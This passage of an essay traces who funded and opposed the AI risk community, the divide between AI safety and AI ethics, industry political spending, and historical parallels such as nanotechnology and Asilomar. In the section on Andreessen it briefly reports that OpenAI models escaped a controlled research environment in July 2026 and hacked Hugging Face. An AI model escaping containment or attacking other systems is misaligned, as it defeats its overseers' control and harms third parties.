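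None of these motives, including Thiel's reasons for funding MIRI, bears on whether an intelligent machine would share human values or could kill everyone. Similarly, a tobacco company's money doesn't make a study's data false, though it does make readers check the data more carefully. The patronage argument is best understood as a reason to ask which other dangers would look just as serious if somebody had spent 20 years and several hundred million dollars making the case for them.

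### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field, well above what chance would produce. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connects a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of such pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random.

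Some of their other results are less striking than they look. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a handful of people. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were randomly shuffled, so most of the concentration arises because a few researchers have a great many coauthors. About half of the 4,564 authors had also used the vocabulary of both fields somewhere in their papers, so they share some subjects with the other side even if they seldom write with its researchers.

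Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what researchers write about each other. They had a language model read 3,555 papers, about half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety researchers, including work that never went through peer review. It put 95.4% of the papers in a category they call disengagement, meaning that the paper did not seriously address the other field or connect its concerns with its own. The remaining 163 papers divide as follows:

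| How the paper treats the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects its way of seeing the problem | 26 | 6 |
| Sets its concerns alongside without much discussion | 24 | 48 |
| Tries to join the two | 21 | 38 |

Open hostility is rare in print, and it comes more often from the ethics side, perhaps because people with less money and influence have more reason to object. The numbers are too small to conclude much more. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also checked 272 of the classifications themselves. At first they agreed with the model only moderately, but agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own answers.

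They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the other side, which is too harsh for most of these papers. Somebody writing about why an image classifier fails in fog has no particular reason to mention the politics of AI ethics. Papers that engage closely with the other field are about three times as likely as the rest to discuss how to give a machine values. Researchers who want to join the fields use safety methods to ask whose values a system should have, while those who reject the other field doubt that anyone can combine people's conflicting values into a single target.

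For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Researchers from technical, social and policy backgrounds gave similar ratings to the seriousness of four risks, including human extinction, but they differed over method. Technical researchers valued studies of people less than social researchers did, and worked with other disciplines less often. One interviewee said "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same."

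Bo and colleagues recruited mainly at a conference meant to bring the fields together, so they probably missed the angriest people on both sides. One policy researcher said that even this conference leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

### Whose safety?

The latest criticism is that AI safety ignores race. Of the 2,182 safety papers Silva identified, eight mentioned race in their abstracts, and none named Black people or the African diaspora. About 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva interprets this through the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the prosperous white man as representative of all humanity. On this reading, harm counts as a catastrophe only if it would reach him too, and is otherwise classed as bias.

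Part of the result follows from how Silva defined the fields. Silva instructed the language model to classify most work on social bias in chatbots as ethics, which was bound to make safety researchers look indifferent to it. Silva acknowledges this and also uses other measures, including the wording of the 254 papers that focus on race, whichever field they belong to. Only three of those papers describe racial harm as a matter of safety.

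This gap matters because safety measures can themselves cause racial harm. Several of the papers found that filters meant to remove toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. A company that installs such a filter to make its chatbot safe makes it worse for some users, but under the field's usual definition, studying that harm is not safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simpler definition that counts any research aimed at reducing harm from AI as safety research. They find it appealing but at odds with how people in the field talk.

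Silva's figures also complicate both sides' arguments. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were about scheming AI, methods of controlling it, dangerous abilities or biological weapons. Nearly three-quarters were about how models work inside, how to attack them and how to train them to behave. Rich donors' fear of extinction may have enlarged the field, but its members' papers at these conferences are mostly about ordinary faults in language models. That makes it hard to blame talk of the apocalypse for the absence of race from their papers. A simpler explanation is that they test models on benchmarks and seldom study people. About 1% of safety papers studied people, compared with about 10% of ethics papers.

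### Causes other than money

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) counts financial interests and competition among the causes of the divide but calls it simplistic to blame them alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding may be the main reason for the hostility, but they did not study it. At least four other factors would have kept the fields apart even if none of the donors had been technologists or billionaires.

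The two communities drew different people. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, 56.5% of LessWrong users work in computing and 63.9% accept consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. Someone who adds up outcomes will nearly always consider extinction a more serious problem than discrimination, whether or not they receive a grant. Ethics researchers more often come from the social sciences, and some belong to groups that faulty systems have harmed.

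Studying people is slow and expensive. One of Bo's interviewees had to abandon an experiment that would have cost $300,000, while another said a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. A young computer scientist who wants to publish will usually choose computational work, regardless of what donors think.

The rift is partly political. Many ethics researchers see the power of technology companies as the main problem. LessWrong users lean towards a progressive kind of libertarianism, and the early community hoped to work through those companies or get ahead of them. Metcalf, who edited the *First Monday* issue with Jenna Burrell, said that some of its papers had struggled to find a publisher because earlier reviewers disliked their discussion of power.

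The worst fighting came in 2023, when reporters and governments suddenly wanted experts on AI and both fields were offering them. People who had ignored each other for years were now competing for attention.

Courting technologists and billionaires made the rift worse. Disagreements about method seldom lead to accusations of eugenics. Ethics researchers already distrusted technology companies when Google forced Gebru out, and within two years they saw a rival field receive large sums from people who owned shares in AI companies. If university grants had paid for AI safety, the two fields would probably have kept ignoring each other, as most of their members still do.

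### Attempts to work together

Even in 2023, some people on both sides signed the same document. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* lists Gebru and several Google DeepMind researchers among the supporters of a statement against AI harms. A working group led by Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, said that both present harms and uncertain future ones needed urgent attention. Roytburg and Miller also count the 2023 call for a pause as common ground, which is generous, given that Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors criticized it.

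Recent proposals are more practical. Roytburg and Miller want benchmarks that a model can pass only by both resisting misuse and treating different groups fairly. They suggest that ethics researchers use the safety field's tools for looking inside models when they audit systems for bias. Safety researchers who want AI to follow "human values" could borrow ethics researchers' methods for asking people what they value. They also want conferences to have reviewers from both fields on each panel, so that papers combining the two aren't rejected because reviewers know only one.

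Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the best place to start is tests of AI systems, because researchers in both fields already complain that many tests do not measure what they claim to. They also suggest studying how safeguards interfere with one another, as the toxicity filters do. They ask how to create places for joint work that don't depend on either side's funders, but don't have an answer yet.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conference Bo and colleagues used for recruiting, is the most ambitious attempt so far to bring the fields together. One participant said its efforts to do so "didn't quite work this year". The same person thought social scientists should go and talk to safety researchers instead of waiting for an invitation.

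## Donors who changed sides and the political attack on billionaire funding

AI ethics researchers complained that the AI risk community's donors were helping the AI companies, while technology investors complained from 2023 that the same donors were holding the companies back. In 2025 Donald Trump's White House repeated the investors' complaint. By then Peter Thiel, the Singularity Institute's first famous patron, had turned against the people he had once funded, and Elon Musk was running his own AI company.

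### Thiel and the Antichrist

Thiel now describes people who want to restrain AI as a threat to civilisation. In June 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that a world tyrant might come to power by talking constantly about existential risk and the need to regulate it. That autumn he gave a sold-out series of lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, whom he expects to halt technological progress and promise safety through a "one world government". He named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

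In 2026 Thiel took the lectures to Paris, Rome and Nashville. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that he told his Nashville audience that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". He was attacking the success of recruiting that his own money had helped to start. Critics have noted that the Antichrist he describes closely resembles someone who wants to regulate his businesses.

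Thiel may have changed less than MIRI did. When he began giving, it still hoped to build a safe general AI, and Holden Karnofsky had the impression in 2012 that Thiel wanted faster innovation in general. MIRI now wants governments to halt AI development. Thiel had backed an ambitious technology project, and he had little reason to support a halt.

The community has no visible influence over Thiel now. It never had much to bargain with, and by 2015 it no longer depended on his money. But he is close to Trump and Vice President JD Vance, so his hostility could easily harm the community more than his $1.6 million helped it.

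### Musk and xAI

Musk is harder to classify. In 2023 he signed the letter asking for a six-month pause and founded xAI to compete with OpenAI, which he had helped to start. He accused OpenAI of training its chatbot to be politically correct, which he considered teaching it to lie. He wanted a "maximum truth-seeking" AI and thought it would probably spare humanity because people are an interesting part of the universe. Yudkowsky had given up a similar hope by about 2003. Musk had accepted the community's warning without accepting its main argument for why the problem is hard.

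Musk's politics have been just as mixed. In 2024 he supported a California AI safety bill that most of the industry opposed. In October 2025, when a White House adviser accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, Musk publicly endorsed the adviser in one word, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Hoffman had just praised four AI companies, not including xAI, for trying to be careful, and had complained of bots that "sometimes go full-fascist". Three months earlier, xAI's chatbot, Grok, had praised Hitler.

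In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and both Musk and Sam Altman backed him. By then Musk had a commercial reason to be friendlier to Anthropic, because it was renting his data centre. But he has also been saying for more than a decade that AI is dangerous.

The community has kept more influence over Musk's opinions than over his companies. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety became an adviser to xAI when it launched, but an adviser has no authority over a company's owner.

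### Open Philanthropy's advisers in Washington

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI advisers in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. The three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a licence for work on advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

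Open Philanthropy was also funding the researchers those offices turned to for advice. It had given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University, and in the spring of 2023 it gave $15.5 million to the RAND Corporation. That April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, sent a licensing proposal to several people at another policy network. He told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal was not final.

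Critics saw a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was one of Anthropic's trustees. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that a licensing system would entrench the leading companies because few companies could cope with it.

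Horizon answered that it did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in selecting the fellows. Both organisations pointed out that other nonprofits also pay for fellows in Congress. Open Philanthropy also said that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy.

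The answer about money is convincing, because a man worth nearly $19 billion who is giving most of it away does not need to rig a licensing system. The answer about views is weaker, because Open Philanthropy said in an August 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, so Fortune (2023) went too far in calling the influence covert. But David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows, and Open Philanthropy could easily have provided it.

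People on both sides agreed that Congress had too few staff who understood the technology. That shortage made the fellows useful, and it was also why a donor with a strong opinion had supplied them. The senators' offices said the fellows worked under supervision, and Congress never passed the licensing plan.

### Andreessen's bootleggers

The investor Marc Andreessen made the same complaint about money to defend the industry. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, Andreessen (2023) borrowed an economists' story about the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it because it closed their legal competitors. Andreessen thought that many people who feared AI were sincere, like the Baptists, but that AI companies would write the rules and use them to keep out start-ups. He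 also argued that some people who seemed sincere were profiting too, because they were "paid to be doomers".

In October 2023, three days after Politico's report, Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that people would die if AI were slowed, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". He also listed the ideas behind what he called a 60-year campaign against technology, and put "existential risk" first.

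The bootlegger story describes a real danger. Large banks, Andreessen's main example, did grow larger after the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. But if arguments are to be judged by who pays for them, the same test applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, followed one of its links to people supposedly paid to attack AI and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI.

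Andreessen also answered the argument itself. He wrote that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. His reply has aged badly, because in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. People could find this alarming without believing the models were alive.

### Sacks and regulatory capture

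David Sacks, an investor and former PayPal executive, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. That October he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the state to make rules that serve its own interests, for example by shutting out competitors. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using California to make law for the whole country.

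A month later Sacks extended the charge to the donors, calling the $1 billion he said they had spent "propaganda money". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces that figure to the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had added up what Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried had spent on existential risk from AI. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

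The total is plausible, since Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute alone was reportedly worth $500 million. But Weiss-Blatt counted money for studying the risk as well as for publicising it, and a grant to a mathematician does little to change American public opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. Polling supports him, which suggests that the donors' money did not determine what the public worries about.

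Anthropic had a good answer on California's SB 53. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointed out that the law makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. A successful start-up will eventually exceed that revenue, but by then it can afford to publish a document. Sacks's charge fits the licensing proposals of 2023 better, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners".

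Sacks repeated the accusation on a podcast in August 2026, after he had left the White House. He said a regulator would handicap the country against China and would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. Amodei conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power. He denied that warnings had made the public dislike AI, and instead blamed the industry for not yet delivering the benefits it had promised.

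### What the industry spends on politics

Sacks and Andreessen wrote as if the money mostly supported caution about AI. The AI industry has since spent heavily on elections. Its largest political group, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in OpenAI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan 2026) says the group aims to block state rules on AI and punish the politicians who propose them. In 2015, Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would support all regulation.

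A rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that nobody spend the company's money on elections.

| Purpose | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First Horizon fellows, 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Nearly $3 million |
| RAND's work on AI and biosecurity, 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $15.5 million |
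| Georgetown's think tank, 2019 and 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $97 million |
| One congressional primary in New York, 2026 | Leading the Future and Public First | $21.3 million |
| All congressional primaries, 2026 | Leading the Future and Public First | $50.7 million |
| Political groups tied to the industry, before the 2026 midterms | AI companies, executives and investors | Over $180 million |

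The last figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) and includes Anthropic, so it covers both camps. It is nearly as much as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reportedly spent on all its AI work in about two years. The New York primary alone cost seven times what Open Philanthropy had set aside for the first Horizon fellows.

The spending has won little goodwill. The New York candidate, Alex Bores, had written a state bill to regulate AI, and he lost in June. But by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Sledge was told that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was. Citing the same investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) says that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general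 election and reported having $34 million in hand. Most of the Republicans whom AI groups backed went on to lose, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

These sums make it hard to present AI safety as the better-funded side of the argument. However, Sacks had a stronger case in 2026 than in 2025, because Anthropic was now helping to pay for the campaign for new rules that would cover it.

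### What access to powerful people achieved

Access mattered most inside the companies. Researchers from the community set up or joined the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and founders who shared their worries hired them. Donors helped, most directly through Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, but no law required the teams, few voters had heard of them, and the founders could close them. Yet company rules have sometimes had an effect. Kahn reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold while it added controls. OpenAI said it also did this because an unreleased model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

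Britain founded an AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. Researchers were probably decisive, because ministers suddenly wanted people who understood the most advanced models. Many of them, such as Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, came from the AI risk community. Donors had funded much of the field that trained these researchers, but ChatGPT created the demand for them, and public money paid for the institutes.

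The donors' influence is easiest to trace in the Biden administration. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny, the head of RAND, said that its analyses had informed limits on chip exports and a White House executive action in October 2023. He did not say that they decided either measure, and the head of a think tank has reason to claim influence. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, so that gain from advising the Biden administration was lost.

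*State laws.* Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the stronger bill that Musk had supported in 2024, then asked a group of academics for advice. SB 53 drew on their report, so researchers probably shaped its contents more than donors did. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it. In 2025, 99 senators voted to let states keep passing such laws. No donor in this field could have persuaded that many, and most of them were presumably responding to people in their own states.

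On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments with Trump. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Amodei, Brockman and Mark Zuckerberg among the executives who met him. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supported the rapid building of data centres, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

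Public pressure was probably decisive for the accord. Less than a year earlier, Trump's adviser was calling this kind of concern fear-mongering. Since then, AI had become unpopular enough for Thiel to accuse a former president and a pope of exploiting its unpopularity, and the midterms were five weeks away. Zuckerberg, who had never been close to the AI risk community, spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The older strategy of courting technologists and billionaires also helped, because Musk and Amodei already accepted the argument and had called for a slowdown that same month.

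The commitments have no legal force, though Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

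## Other fields that chose a different first audience

After leaving MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser wrote *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), a report for Open Philanthropy on how other young fields had grown and what philanthropists had done to help. He considered the most useful cases to be those that resembled AI risk research as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016.

### What Muehlhauser found

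Muehlhauser took candidate cases from colleagues' suggestions, an almanac of American giving and earlier research on philanthropy, and read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories. Bioethics was the only field he studied fairly thoroughly. His main finding was that the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and student clubs, often work. But some of his cases came from collections of philanthropists' successes, where failed attempts would be hard to find.

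Two of his fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, grew very slowly. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and only about 250 people had been frozen since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology would rely on tiny machines. Advocates of both went to the popular press before they had done much technical work. The coverage annoyed cryobiologists and chemists, some of whom wrongly suspected that it had brought in a lot of money. The advocates also spoke dismissively of these scientists, whose help they needed most, and the scientists then shut them out. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists changed their society's rules to refuse cryonicists membership and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

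Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether any of this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful. He also had a stake in the answer, because at MIRI he had chosen mathematics over publicity. The AI risk community showed only one of the two bad habits strongly. Yudkowsky dismissed academic AI early, but he wanted to approach the general public last.

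Bioethics shows that outsiders can sometimes succeed without the support of the profession they comment on. American doctors had authority over medical ethics but neglected it, and in 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in it. Theologians and philosophers took up the subject full time, with perhaps $10–20 million from foundations and other funders by the end of the 1970s. When courts and government commissions wanted experts, the bioethicists were ready, and by 1984, 84% of medical schools required a course. The AI risk community was similarly ready when Britain set up its AI safety institute. But the bioethicists had real events to discuss from the start, including heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

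### Drexler and the chemists

Nanotechnology is the closest parallel to AI risk, and the two communities overlapped. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler predicted "assemblers", molecular machines that could make almost anything the laws of nature allow, including copies of themselves. He expected them to cure disease and end pollution, but warned that they and thinking machines could threaten life on Earth. Yudkowsky had a related fear early on, of a nanotechnology war, and Drexler later worked at Bostrom's Oxford institute.

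Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, also founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986. According to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), about 150 people came to its first conference in 1989, and more than half of the talks were about policy, computation theory, social consequences or Drexler's own ideas. Drexler won dedicated followers among computer scientists. One follower, Ralph Merkle of Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, explained that computer scientists were comfortable with assemblers because "You can do it on a computer." Few experimental chemists or physicists believed in assemblers. Merkle was also a director of a cryonics organisation that Drexler advised, which hurt their credibility.

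By 1998 the conference had about 300 participants, more than 120 of them from universities and government laboratories, and a Nobel laureate as its main speaker. The scientists had mostly come to hear about each other's experiments. Drexler gave an angry lunchtime speech against his critics, and nobody got up to argue. Richard Smalley, a chemist who had also won a Nobel Prize, said that Drexler was now "almost a bystander".

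Smalley became interested in nanotechnology by reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. He later campaigned for a national research programme, and in 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. *Chemical & Engineering News* published his and Drexler's letters on the subject on 1 December 2003 in the article *Nanotechnology*, with an introduction by Baum (2003).

Smalley reasoned that every atom near a chemical reaction affects the result, so a machine would need many fingers to control them all. Fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would bring whole molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, where nobody can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler said his factories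 would use conveyors and positioning devices instead of enzymes, and that these would keep apart any molecules that were not supposed to react. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few products could be made this way. Neither could prove his case, because nobody had built such a machine or knew how to.

Smalley disliked Drexler's warning as much as his chemistry, because he feared it would erode public support for nanotechnology. Before he spoke to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston, he read 30 of their essays and found that most of the writers were deeply worried about self-replicating robots. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler thought that the danger was a reason for more research, and that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect be disarming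 itself. OpenAI's founders later argued in much the same way that the danger of AI was a reason to build it.

Federal money went to Smalley's side. Lane and Kalil, who had worked in the Clinton White House, recall that the president decided in late 1999 to make a National Nanotechnology Initiative one of his main budget proposals. It mostly funded chemistry and materials science. Two days after the letters appeared, President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. Drexler had asked for an independent review of molecular manufacturing, but the act instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules fall into place without a machine to move them, as they do when water freezes.

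Drexler's worries got further with Congress than his research plans did. In the act, Congress directed officials to consider self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI "which exceeds human capacity". The Singularity Institute was only three years old when this concern about superhuman AI became law.

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) also considered Drexler's larger question. It found his ideas hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated the key steps, and compared this kind of work to a 1903 Russian study of space travel. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments. It did not agree with Smalley that assemblers were impossible, but by then the programme was well established without Drexler.

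Drexler's choice of audience explains less of this than Muehlhauser implies. He published a paper on molecular engineering in a leading scientific journal in 1981, five years before the popular book, so he had not ignored scientists. He had no experiments, and a better reception in 1986 would not have given him any. The public quarrel with Smalley also came too late to explain Drexler's exclusion. Drexler was already on the margins in 1998, and the research programme began in 2000, before Smalley's article, not in 2003 as Muehlhauser says.

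His popularity may even have helped raise the money. The New Atlantis, a magazine that took his side, argued in 2004 that politicians believed they were investing in his vision. If so, he helped fund a programme that had no place for him. The early AI risk community similarly helped start DeepMind and OpenAI, then had little say in what they did.

However, technologists could do much more for AI than for nanotechnology. Programmers who believed in assemblers still needed chemists to make one, and the chemists weren't interested, but those who believed in AGI could start work on it as soon as somebody like Peter Thiel paid for the computers. Drexler's followers could therefore do little harm, while some of Yudkowsky's readers went on to build the technology he feared.

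### The biologists at Asilomar

Molecular biologists raised the alarm about their own experiments. By 1973 they could make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous germ. In April 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford met a small group of colleagues at MIT to discuss what to do. In July they published an open letter asking biologists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. Time's *Doomsday* lists the experiments as work with animal tumour viruses and work that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium.

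In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, with a few lawyers and 18 reporters. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia credits the meeting with the safety guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued in 1976. The work resumed under these rules, which the NIH relaxed over the following years as the experiments proved safer than Berg's group had feared.

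The biologists won a pause and a set of rules within two years, without a new law, partly because the organisers kept the discussion narrow. They left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, and critics have complained ever since that they treated a public question as a technical one. The public had little say, and some people objected. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up part of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months.

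People who want a pause in AI development often cite Asilomar, but Berg had several advantages over them. He and his colleagues could have done the experiments they were asking others to give up, and they could name those experiments exactly. Most of the scientists they asked depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. Almost nobody was making a profit yet, since Genentech, the first important company in the field, wasn't founded until 1976. By contrast, hardly anyone who signed the 2023 pause letter ran a leading AI company, and those companies had billions of dollars at stake.

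The Singularity Institute could not have held a meeting like Asilomar in 2005, because none of its staff did the research that needed restraining and nobody could have said which AI experiments to stop. Only established AI researchers could have organised such a meeting, and even the panel that Eric Horvitz brought to Asilomar in 2009 was not worried enough to attempt one.

### Climate change

Climate scientists did much of what critics wish the AI risk community had done. They published in journals, persuaded their colleagues and advised governments. A panel of scientists warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965. In 1979 another panel, at the US National Academy of Sciences, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by about 1.5–4.5 °C, a range that later research has narrowed. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that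 the warming had begun, and governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to review the evidence for them.

The climate scientists gained official respect, a permanent place in international politics and a series of treaties, but not prompt cuts in emissions. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate agreement that set no limits for developing countries, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set none. The world now emits over 50% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990. Governments helped make solar and wind power cheap, which may matter more in the end than the treaties, but this took decades.

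Two chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. The chemists had no more standing than the climate scientists, but only a few companies made the gases, and substitutes were on the way. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied most of the world's energy, and their producers could afford to spend a great deal to cast doubt on climate science.

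Environmentalists had earlier shown what public pressure could do. In Muehlhauser's account, the share of Americans who chose air and water pollution as a problem needing more government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. Organisers claimed that 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day that year. Muehlhauser is suspicious of that figure, but even a third of it would be enormous. Congress passed most of the country's main environmental laws in the 1960s and 1970s. Yet one of the most useful, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects, was largely one senator's idea, and the big environmental groups had almost no part in it. People could also see and smell much of the pollution they were angry about, whereas they could not see carbon dioxide or, before 2015, any danger from advanced AI.

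The AI risk community also lacked the kind of evidence that had persuaded climate scientists, who could measure the carbon dioxide in the air and the temperature of the Earth. It had only an argument about a future machine, and professors might not have reached a consensus on that even if the community had approached them politely.

### What the comparisons can support

| Case | First audience | Who controlled the technology | How visible the danger was | Money at stake early on |
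|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | General readers and technologists | Nobody had it; chemists controlled the related research | Not visible | Government grants |
| Recombinant DNA | Other biologists | A few laboratories, mostly with public money | Not visible, but tied to particular experiments | Very little |
| Climate change | Scientists and governments | Most of the world's industry | Measurable, and later plain to see | Most of the world's energy supply |
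| AI, 2000–2015 | Technologists and donors | Nobody had AGI; a few companies led by 2015 | Not visible | Little before 2012, billions soon after |

These cases differ in nearly every respect, so nobody can isolate the effect of the first audience. Muehlhauser also chose them for their resemblance to AI risk, and the biologists and climate scientists are famous partly because of how their stories turned out. Still, the cases suggest that winning over academics would not have been enough. Climate scientists had a consensus and waited decades for serious action. The biologists succeeded quickly because they controlled the research and could stop it without giving up much.

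The comparison with Asilomar suggests that the best time to restrain AI was before about 2012, when there was little money in it. But the evidence was also weakest then, and most AI researchers were least willing to listen. An academic campaign would have had the biologists' advantage only if it had succeeded in those years. If it had succeeded later, when companies were already spending billions, its problem would have been more like the one climate scientists faced.

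Nanotechnology gives some support to a more modest criticism, that the AI risk community should have been politer to the researchers it needed. This would have taken almost no effort, and the community could still have courted technologists. But Drexler's case does not show that politeness would have worked, because chemists had good reasons to doubt him that were unrelated to his manners.

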